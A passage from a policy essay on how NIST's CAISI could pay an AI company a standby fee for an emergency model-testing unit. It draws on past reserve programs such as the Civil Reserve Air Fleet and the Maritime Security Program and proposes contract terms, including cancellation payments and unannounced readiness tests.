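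A standby fee can look wasteful in a quiet year, but emergency buying is often wasteful too. Once the pandemic began, the US government ordered far more ventilators than it turned out to need. In September 2020 it canceled orders for 38,000 ventilators from two other manufacturers because its stockpile was full. It could not say how much it would save, since it was still negotiating the cost of ending the contracts (*Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). In Germany, the Bundesrechnungshof found that the government spent €5.9 billion on 5.8 billion masks, distributed only 1.7 billion of them at home and has destroyed more than half.

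### Airliners on call

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has the best record of any program here. Since the early 1950s, US airlines have promised aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime charter flights and cargo, and for contracts to carry government employees at agreed fares, but they receive no standby fee. When the military activates the fleet, it pays for the flights. People who want the government to reserve AI computing have proposed copying this model.

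The military has activated the fleet three times:

- For the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, airlines carried roughly 60% of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo.
- For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the military called up passenger aircraft for about four months.
- For the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021, it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They did not fly into Kabul, but carried evacuees onward from bases in other countries.

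The planes in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet were ready because airlines fly them every day. Their crews stay in practice, regulators inspect them anyway, and the government doesn't have to pay for idle planes. The program's weakness is that airlines can lose business when the military takes their planes. After the Gulf War, some airlines worried that competitors had won over their customers, and the government had to make membership more attractive. It now generally requires airlines to join the fleet before they can bid to provide discounted fares for government employees.

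The money also depends on how much the military flies. Demand rises in wartime and falls afterward, so the airlines have no steady income from this work, although there is also no fixed budget for Congress to cut. In 2008 Congress let the Pentagon guarantee the airlines a minimum amount of business, based on the Pentagon's recent spending.

Small charter airlines can become dangerously dependent on military flights. ATA Airlines got its military flights through a team led by FedEx, which decided in 2008 to drop ATA. ATA shut down that April and blamed the lost business. A jury awarded it about $66 million, but an appeals court threw out the award because the letter ATA relied on was too vague to be a binding contract. A small AI evaluator that joined a reserve through a larger contractor could face the same risk, even if the government kept every promise.

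### Sixty cargo ships

The Maritime Security Program pays the owners of sixty private ships a standby fee in cash. The ships carry ordinary commercial cargo under the US flag, but their owners must make them and related port and transport services available to the military in a war or national emergency. In fiscal 2024 the program paid $5.3 million per ship, for a total of $318 million.

The fee is meant to offset the cost of operating under the US flag, mainly higher wages for American crews. In 2018 the annual fee was $5 million per ship, but officials estimated the extra cost at $6.2 million to $6.5 million. Owners have to cover the difference from other income, including government cargo that the law reserves for US-flag ships. If that cargo declines, an owner may want to leave even if the government pays the fee on time.

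Congress has also underfunded the program. The automatic budget cuts of 2013 left it without enough money to pay every ship in full. The agreements depend on appropriations, but if Congress doesn't fund one, the law releases the owner from the duty to serve and lets the ship move to a foreign flag. The owner may still lose money, but doesn't have to keep the ship ready without pay. An AI company whose agreement wasn't funded could similarly return its engineers to commercial work.

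The military has never activated the wider sealift agreement that the ships' owners must join, because companies have carried military cargo under ordinary contracts. US-flag commercial ships carried more than 90% of the supplies that went by sea to American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2009. The program helped keep those ships and their crews available, although some owners might have kept a few ships under the US flag without it.

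The government's own reserve ships have done worse, probably because they are old and spend most of their time in port. In September 2019 the military ordered 33 of them to sail at short notice. Based on the results and the number of ships already out of service, it estimated that only about 41% of the fleet could have carried out its mission. The military learned much more from this test than it would have from another declaration of readiness, and finding the problem this way did far less harm than finding it in a war would have.

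### Rare earths and missiles

Two recent sets of deals are closer in size to what a large AI company might demand. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, a material used in strong magnets. If the market price is $70, the government pays the remaining $40. Once MP's new magnet factory is running, the government receives 30% of any amount above $110, whereas a buyer who only pays a standby fee gets no share when prices are high.

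The Pentagon also promised that customers would buy all of the new factory's magnets for ten years, guaranteed the factory operating earnings of at least $140 million a year, and invested $400 million in MP's shares. The price support began in the last quarter of 2025, but the factory is not due to open until 2028, so most of the promised capacity does not exist yet. Some later payments depend on money that Congress has not provided. Holding shares in a supplier gives a government another reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to favor that supplier over competitors.

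In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a plan to raise production of Patriot interceptor missiles from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years. In February RTX announced five similar agreements, including one to make more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles a year. These framework agreements set target quantities, but the orders themselves need funding from Congress.

Funding for multiyear munitions purchases is incomplete. The Senate's draft bill for them was not law as of December 5, 2026, and stopgap budgets usually bar the Pentagon from raising production rates or starting new multiyear contracts. Missile makers have strong reasons to expect the money, since the military needs the missiles and both parties have supported buying more. An AI testing unit would have weaker support in Congress and no history of large orders.

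### How the programs compare

| Program | Did the money arrive? | Was the capacity there when needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | About 59% of the fund | Very little at the start of the 2022 mpox outbreak | Doses expired |
| US vaccine plants | Yes for building, mostly no for standby | Not reliably | Too little regular work |
| EU FAB | Apparently, so far | No known activation | Readiness unproven |
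| Newport ventilator | Yes, on a small contract | No | A larger company bought the supplier |
| Philips ventilator | Yes | No, deliveries were late | Repeated extensions |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Yes, as peacetime business | Yes, three times | Airlines fear losing customers |
| Maritime Security Program | Mostly, with a shortfall in 2013 | Yes, without formal activation | Fee below the extra cost |
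| MP Materials | Yes, so far | Magnet factory due in 2028 | Later payments need new funding |
| Missile agreements | Only in part | Too early to know | Orders depend on Congress |

The transport programs did best, and both reserve equipment that companies use every day. The comparison is rough, though, because the military had many chances to use airliners and ships in wars, while most of the health programs faced one major test or none. The programs also differed in size, management and difficulty, so regular use can't explain all of the gap in results.

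AI is harder to reserve than an airliner or a ship for three reasons. The first is that it becomes outdated quickly. A ten-year-old cargo ship still carries containers, and it can stay in the Maritime Security Program until it is 25. If an AI company replaces its best model every six months, a five-year contract will cover ten generations of models. A government can lose a reserve by failing to renew it even when the product lasts for years, as happened with the smallpox vaccine. With AI, the staff may need new tools and training several times a year.

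The second difference is the number of suppliers. In 2021 the air fleet had about 450 aircraft from 24 airlines, so the military could take two to four planes from each of six airlines without seriously harming any of them. If one airline had refused, another could have flown the route. There are only a few leading AI companies, and there is no good substitute for the developer when a model needs repair, so the government can't spread the burden this way. The company that does the work may fall behind its competitors.

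The third difference is private demand. Workers at the vaccine plants lost their skills because there was no demand for their work. AI companies have plenty of paying customers, so their engineers stay in practice without government help, at least on ordinary commercial work. But that demand also makes it expensive to move those engineers to government work, and government business is a weaker incentive for a large AI company than for a charter airline.

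The best comparison therefore depends on what the government reserves. Computing time is fairly similar to an airliner, since several companies can supply it and use it every day, and a buyer can check that it works. A team that can repair one particular model is more like Newport's ventilator, because the government depends on a single supplier whose owners may have other priorities.

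## How to write a reservation contract that companies will believe

The company that builds the emergency testing unit could lose its $60 million if Congress doesn't fund the later years, the agency changes its mind, the money comes too late, or a new rule makes the unit much more expensive to run. Each measure in this table addresses some of those risks, and each requires the public to give something up, usually the freedom to spend the money differently later.

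| Device | Risk it removes | Cost to the public | Could CAISI use it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price set aside at signing | A later budget cut or shutdown | Other projects can't use the $100M | Yes in law, but it lacks the money |
| Statutory duty to pay | Congress refusing to fund fees already earned | Less yearly control over spending | No, it needs legislation |
| Third party holding the funds | Late payment, or refusal by the agency | The holder's charges, and less leverage over the company | Probably not with appropriated money |
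| Several buyers | Losing all income when one buyer leaves | Slow negotiations and disputes over priority | Yes, through parallel contracts |
| Cancellation payment | Losing the set-up cost when the government leaves | A large payment for a unit it no longer has | Yes in law, but it lacks the money |
| Price adjustment | Extra costs from new rules | A less predictable bill | Mostly, with a cap |

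### Setting the money aside

If CAISI commits the full $100 million on the day it signs, later budget fights can't stop the fees. The money stays in the Treasury until each fee falls due, so the government doesn't have to borrow any earlier. The main drawback is that CAISI can't use the money for anything else, even if changes in AI make another need more urgent. The company still bears some risk, because an official can terminate the contract for convenience and free any money left after the settlement.

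An agency also has to begin the work in the fiscal year its money is for. A multiyear contract can then use that money for later years. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2013) describes a contract that the National Cancer Institute signed on September 26, 2008, four days before the fiscal year ended. The institute first put in $15 million, and by September 30 it had added $326 million of the same year's money for work that would start in the next fiscal year. GAO agreed with the health department that this violated the Antideficiency Act. CAISI is in a better position than most agencies because its recent research money doesn't expire.

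### A duty to pay, or a dedicated account

A statutory duty to pay protects a company if Congress refuses to fund a fee the company has already earned, as it protected the health insurers. Only Congress can create this duty, and recent proposals for CAISI would only authorize spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would authorize $10 million for 2027, and *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for three years. Congress could add a duty to pay in one sentence, with a limit such as $20 million a year through 2031.

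The discussion draft offers a useful alternative by letting CAISI charge fees to large AI developers and the auditors it licenses, and spend the money from a Treasury account without waiting for an appropriation. Split among six developers, a $20 million standby fee would be about $3.3 million each. Funding contracts this way would suit an independent evaluator better than a developer, which would be getting some of its own money back. But the draft's CAISI provisions, including the account, would expire after three years, so a company couldn't rely on them for a five-year contract.

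### Letting someone else hold the money

A bank or nonprofit could hold the fees and release each one when an independent assessor confirms that the unit is ready. The World Bank did something similar for the pneumococcal vaccine donors. An official who had lost interest in the contract could then not stop the payments by ignoring invoices. The company's protection depends on how much the third party holds. If it holds only the current year's $20 million, the company is protected against late payment that year but has no added protection for the other four years.

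US agencies generally can't pay for services before they receive them, so CAISI would probably need legislation before it could hand appropriated money to a trustee. A philanthropic funder could use a trustee today. Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium, in which government, industry and philanthropy would jointly fund technology for checking how companies use their chips. It would distribute grants and run prizes, so it might also be able to hold standby fees, although they don't suggest this. Companies that belong to the consortium shouldn't decide whether a competitor has earned its fee.

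### Buying together

Pooled commitments can be large. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal. When Frontier launched in 2022, the world had spent only about $30 million on carbon removal.

Suppose four buyers each pay $5 million of the testing unit's fee, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in the first year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four leave is 0.16%. The chance that at least two stay, which is enough to cover the $8 million upkeep, is 97%. But the chance that all four stay is 41%, so the company should expect a shortfall. Pooling makes its income steadier without raising the average, so the company still needs a cancellation payment from each buyer to recover its set-up cost. The buyers' decisions may also not be independent, since all of them could decide to leave after a few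 quiet years.

Transformer reports that CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, so parallel contracts with one supplier seem feasible. The contracts would need to specify which government the unit serves first if a model fails in both countries on the same day.

A foundation could help by guaranteeing the cancellation payment. If the government paid the first fee and then left, the foundation would owe the company the remaining $48 million of the set-up cost. The guarantee would cost the foundation about $20 million on average if the risk of cancellation in each later year were 20%, and about $6 million if it were 5%. CAISI could then probably sign with only the first year's $20 million, because it would owe nothing for leaving. But officials could cancel at the foundation's expense, so the foundation might insist that the government pay a share.

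Donors can also give money directly to the government. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets NIST accept cash from industry, and the Commerce Department can hold gifts in a separate Treasury fund. But the commerce secretary controls payments from that fund (U.S. Code), so the company would still depend on the department's goodwill. CAISI should refuse money from an AI developer for testing that developer's own models.

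### The cancellation payment

A cancellation payment is a sum, fixed in advance, that the government owes if it ends the contract early through no fault of the company. For the testing unit, it should equal the part of the $60 million set-up cost that the fees have not yet covered. Each year's $20 million fee leaves $12 million after upkeep, so the payment falls by $12 million a year.

| When the government cancels | Recovered from fees | Cancellation payment | Total recovered |
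|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first fee | $0 | $60M | $60M |
| Before the second fee | $12M | $48M | $60M |
| Before the third fee | $24M | $36M | $60M |
| Before the fourth fee | $36M | $24M | $60M |
| Before the fifth fee | $48M | $12M | $60M |
| Never | $60M | $0 | $60M |

With the payment, the company recovers its set-up cost in every case, so it can accept $20 million a year. Without it, the company would need about $30.3 million a year, because at a 20% yearly risk of cancellation it could expect only 2.69 paid years.

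Combining a lower fee with cancellation payments doesn't automatically save the government money. If the true risk is 20%, the government can expect to pay $60 million toward set-up under either contract. With the higher fee, it pays $22.3 million a year above upkeep for an average of 2.69 years. With the lower fee, it pays an average of $32.3 million in fees toward set-up and $27.7 million in cancellation payments.

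The government saves money when companies overestimate the risk of cancellation. In the next table, the company always believes this risk is 20%.

| True yearly risk of cancellation | Expected bill for set-up with a $30.3M fee | Expected bill with a $20M fee and cancellation payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $112M | $60M |
| 5% | $96M | $60M |
| 10% | $82M | $60M |
| 20% | $60M | $60M |
| 30% | $43M | $60M |

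A government that knows it is reliable should offer to pay companies if it cancels. One that expects to cancel often would pay less by offering a higher fee instead, at least until companies noticed how often it cancelled. A company may therefore learn something about a government's reliability from the contract it prefers to offer.

The payment also makes hold-up much harder. After the first year, the government might threaten to cancel unless the company accepted a fee cut to $10 million. The company would earn only $8 million after upkeep over the next four years if it accepted, but it would receive $48 million if it refused and the government canceled. The government therefore gains nothing from the threat unless it actually wants to end the contract.

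The cancellation payment also gives the government a better reason to stay. Under the $30.3 million contract, officials save $30.3 million for each year they cancel, even though keeping the unit ready costs only $8 million, so they might close a unit that provides $25 million of protection a year. With the cancellation payment, leaving before the third fee saves $60 million in fees but costs $36 million. The difference of $24 million equals three years' upkeep, so the government comes out ahead only if the protection over those years is worth less than that.

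The main danger is setting the cancellation payment too high. Many of the unit's chips and engineers could go back to commercial work, so the payment schedule should count only spending that the company can't recover. Otherwise the company might profit from cancellation and try to cause it. The contract should also cap the payment at what the company has spent so far, in case the government cancels while the unit is half built.

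### Why the payment needs money behind it

The Antideficiency Act bars CAISI from promising to pay $48 million on cancellation unless it has the funds, because the promise itself commits public money. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, money a civilian agency sets aside to cover the cost of ending a multiyear contract stays available until the agency has paid that cost, so the company shouldn't need to wait for a court award.

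CAISI would need $68 million at signing, including a $48 million reserve that can shrink by $12 million a year. Because the money doesn't expire, CAISI could probably put each released $12 million toward the next fee and add only $8 million. The total is still $100 million, but CAISI needs about two-thirds of it in the first year. An agency with $10 million a year might manage the later $8 million payments but couldn't provide the $68 million due at signing.

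Subpart 17.1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation produces nearly the same schedule. The government can't cancel the first year of a federal multiyear contract, so there is no $60 million step. The maximum payment then falls in proportion to the remaining work, from $48 million to $36 million, $24 million and $12 million. Set-up costs can include special test equipment and training for a specialized team. Officials estimate these costs for an "average" contractor, so a company with unusually high costs might not recover all of them. If the maximum payment is above $20 million, a civilian agency must notify Congress and wait 30 days.

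Under these rules, the government cancels the contract if the contracting officer fails to confirm by a set date that money is available. If that date is October 1 and Congress doesn't pass the budget until January, the contract could end even though nobody wanted it to. A date of April 30 would be safer, but the contract would then have to cover upkeep during the wait, about $4.7 million for seven months.

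The Defense Department has more freedom in how it covers cancellation costs. For multiyear purchases of goods, it can pay them from the contract's original funding, from other current funds for similar goods, or from a later appropriation (U.S. Code). For some large service contracts, it must tell Congress how much of the cancellation cost it has not budgeted for (U.S. Code). It could sign the testing contract with less money in reserve, but the company would then depend more on a future Congress for payment.

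According to Mondaq's *FAR Overhaul Series FAR Part 17 Special Contracting Methods*, a recent rewrite of the federal rules keeps the five-year limit on multiyear contracts but allows longer option periods. Longer options wouldn't reassure a company, because the government can decline an option without paying.

### Adjusting the price when the rules change

Some multiyear federal service contracts already include a narrow version of this device, a standard clause that raises the price when minimum wages under federal labor law go up. A testing contract could extend the idea to other rules. If an order barred foreign nationals from the unit and replacing them cost $3 million a year, the fee would rise from $20 million to $23 million. If a new rule reduced the company's costs, the fee would fall.

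The clause needs a limit, because an open-ended promise to cover the cost of any future law would commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A cap of $5 million a year, with money set aside for it, avoids this. If costs exceeded the cap, either side could end the contract, and the government would owe the cancellation payment. If a government order stopped the unit from working altogether, the company should keep receiving its fee for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and officials should suspend readiness tests.

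A variable price can also settle the earlier disagreement over how likely Congress is to make testing units compulsory in two years. The government could pay $8 million a year for upkeep, plus $60 million at the end of the second year only if Congress hadn't passed the law. It would pay $16 million in total if the law passed and $76 million if it didn't. The company could accept this whatever it thought of the odds, but the agency would have to set aside the $60 million at the start.

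### What CAISI could sign now

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can already negotiate most of these terms. Since 2022, it has been able to enter into "other transactions" to carry out its legal purposes, "on such terms as it may determine appropriate". The Commerce Department must report each year on how NIST uses this power (U.S. Code). Such an agreement could include the $60 million first step, the adjustment for new rules and the company's duties described below. It wouldn't give CAISI any money or exempt it from the Antideficiency Act.

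NIST or the Commerce Department should sign the contract, because CAISI may not last. Of the two House proposals, one would let CAISI's legal basis expire after three years and the other after six. The contract should name another office to take over if CAISI closes, so the company always knows who can call on the unit and who approves its invoices.

### Making sure the unit is ready

A company with a guaranteed fee has less reason to keep its best people on call. The most useful protection is an unannounced test. Twice a year, on random dates, an official would give the company 48 hours to begin work. The named team would then have to test a current model in which an independent evaluator had hidden several flaws. The evaluator would record how quickly the team started and how many flaws it found.

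Failing a readiness test should cost the company more than it saves by cheating. Suppose it secretly lends the team to a commercial project for half of each year and saves $4 million a year. With two random tests a year, it will fail one on average, so cheating is unprofitable if each failure costs more than $4 million. Losing a quarter's fee, $5 million, is enough. American courts may refuse to enforce a clause that looks like a punishment, so the contract should make readiness a condition of earning that quarter's fee.

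Tests are also sometimes wrong. If a unit that is ready fails 10% of the time, the company loses $1 million a year on average and will add that to its price. A second attempt within 30 days would reduce this cost, though the company should lose part of the fee even if it passes the second time. After three failures in two years, the government should be able to end the contract without a cancellation payment.

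An agency that can withhold fees after a failed test has a reason to fail its supplier when money is short. BARDA delayed declaring its vaccine plants ready because it couldn't afford the fees. An outside evaluator should therefore judge the tests, and the agency should spend any withheld fees on more tests instead of keeping the money for its general budget.

The unit must also keep up with new models. The contract should give the company 14 days to update its tools after employees of any covered developer start using a more capable model for their own work. This would need matching access agreements with the other developers, since one company can't promise access to a rival's model. When the supplier tests its own model, the evaluator should check that officials receive the same version its researchers use. A missed update should count as a failed test, and the fee should include the expected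 cost of updates.

### If someone buys the company

A takeover like Newport's could leave the testing unit with an owner that has little interest in it. Federal law usually requires the government's consent before a company transfers a contract. But a buyer that acquires the company's shares may not need consent, because the same company still holds the contract.

The contract therefore needs a separate clause on changes of ownership. The company should give 60 days' notice of a sale, and the new owner should promise in writing to keep the team and budget for the rest of the term. If the new owner develops models that the unit tests, the government should be able to end the contract without a cancellation payment and move the work elsewhere. The government should also have a license to use the testing tools, with a copy stored outside the company. Otherwise, after two years the government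 would have paid $24 million toward a unit that the new owner could close.

These terms make an evaluator harder to sell, so its investors will probably want a higher fee. Limiting the restrictions to the company's testing unit would reduce that cost.

### Who comes first, and what the government may do

The government should have first call on the reserved staff and computing, even if a private customer offers more. The company has to include this priority in its commercial contracts, or serving the government could breach them. The priority should cover only the reserved capacity and a fixed number of days, perhaps 60 a year. A broader right could drive away private customers, as it did at the American vaccine plants.

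The company also needs limits on how officials use the unit. Officials should be able to use it to test, secure and correct AI systems, and to defend against their misuse. They should be able to run versions with reduced safeguards for tests, but not keep those versions afterward or use them in operations.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars the company's system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. Listing the permitted uses is safer, because officials then can't argue over whether a new use falls under a particular ban.

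Technical control helps too, because a court usually rules long after the misuse. OpenAI runs its Pentagon models only in the cloud and controls access and monitoring. A testing company could similarly keep the reduced-safeguard models on its own secured machines and record every session. A referee chosen in advance could settle disputes within a day while testing continues.

The government may not accept these limits. The General Services Administration, which manages much civilian procurement, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing lawful government requests because of the supplier's policies. The clause would conflict with these limits if it applied to safety testing. But the limits cover only this unit, and the government can buy other services under other contracts.

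Companies will also worry that officials could use what they learn in testing to regulate them. Both House proposals would bar governments from using information given to CAISI to regulate the company that provided it. This would encourage companies to share bad news, but it goes too far if a test reveals an immediate danger. A contract can't override such a law, so Congress should include an exception for imminent harm.

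### Should one government bind the next?

These measures make the promise harder to break, which raises a democratic objection. Voters may elect a new Congress partly because they want public money spent differently. An outgoing government could sign long contracts with companies it likes and leave its successors to pay for them. A binding contract could also tie the public to a poor supplier or a type of testing that no longer works.

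CAISI's history gives some support to both sides. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as an AI safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. A new government was entitled to do that, but Representative Obernolte told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte wants the center to have a long-term mission, but the April bill he sponsored would end its legal basis after six years.

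A cancellation payment binds a future government only modestly. A new Congress can still close the testing unit, and pays only for set-up work that an earlier government ordered. Government bonds and leases bind successors in the same way. The objection to binding successors is stronger when the government can't leave the contract at all, so there is good reason to avoid such contracts.

Three limits can reduce the burden further, and they affect credibility very differently:

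- **A shorter term.** Over three years, the company needs $28 million a year to cover set-up and upkeep. The government could then renew for two years at about $8 million a year, for the same total of $100 million. The company's set-up cost is just as safe, but the government loses its guaranteed access after the third year and might face a much higher price at renewal.
- **A cap on liability.** If the cancellation payment can't exceed $30 million, the company risks losing part of its investment in the first three years. At a 20% yearly risk of cancellation, it needs a fee of about $23.6 million. That gives up about a third of the reduction from $30.3 million to $20 million.
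- **Competition.** The government could invite rival bids halfway through and switch to a better supplier. If it pays the first company the agreed cancellation sum, the promise loses no credibility, but the public may pay for set-up twice. If it can switch without paying, even a 5% yearly chance of this, with no other risk, raises the fee to about $22 million.

The shorter term seems best when AI is changing quickly and several companies could do the work. If there is only one supplier, competition won't hold down the price, so the government may need the full five years to protect itself from an increase. A cap is most useful when the agency can't fund the full reserve. The government doesn't need any of these limits to deal with a supplier that fails its tests, because it can dismiss that supplier without a cancellation payment.

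### A model set of terms

These terms fit the five-year testing unit under an other transaction agreement. The figures come from the example and would need to change for a real contract.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Parties | NIST signs for the government. If CAISI closes, a named office takes over its role. |
| Capacity | The company keeps a named team, secured computing and testing tools ready to start within 48 hours. |
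| Length | Five years. The government may seek rival bids after the third year. |
| Standby fee | $20M a year, in quarterly payments of $5M. |
| Call price | $10M for each call, plus up to $1M for a fast start. |
| Cancellation | If the government leaves before the first to fifth yearly fee without the company being at fault, it pays up to $60M, $48M, $36M, $24M or $12M. It subtracts anything the company hasn't spent or can reuse. |
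| Money | NIST sets aside $68M at signing for the first fee and the cancellation payment, and further money for calls and price changes. |
| Late budgets | NIST has until April 30 to confirm each later year's money. It pays for upkeep while the company waits. |
| New rules | The fee rises or falls with the cost of new rules, by up to $5M a year. Beyond that, either side may leave and the cancellation payment is due. |
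| Government orders | If an order stops the unit, fees continue for 90 days and readiness tests stop. |
| Readiness | An outside evaluator runs two unannounced tests a year. The company loses $5M for each failure, or $2M if it passes a second attempt within 30 days. |
| Poor performance | After three failures in two years, the government may leave without a cancellation payment. |
| New models | The company updates the unit within 14 days of a covered developer's first internal use of a more capable model, if it has access. |
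| Sale of the company | The new owner takes on every duty. If it develops models that the unit tests, the government may leave without a cancellation payment and keep using the tools. |
| Priority | The government comes before private customers for the reserved capacity, for up to 60 days a year. |
| Permitted use | Testing, securing and correcting AI systems, and defending against their misuse. Models with reduced safeguards stay on the company's secured machines. |
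| Disputes | A referee named in the contract rules within one day on urgent questions of use, and within 30 days on money. Testing and undisputed payments continue meanwhile. |
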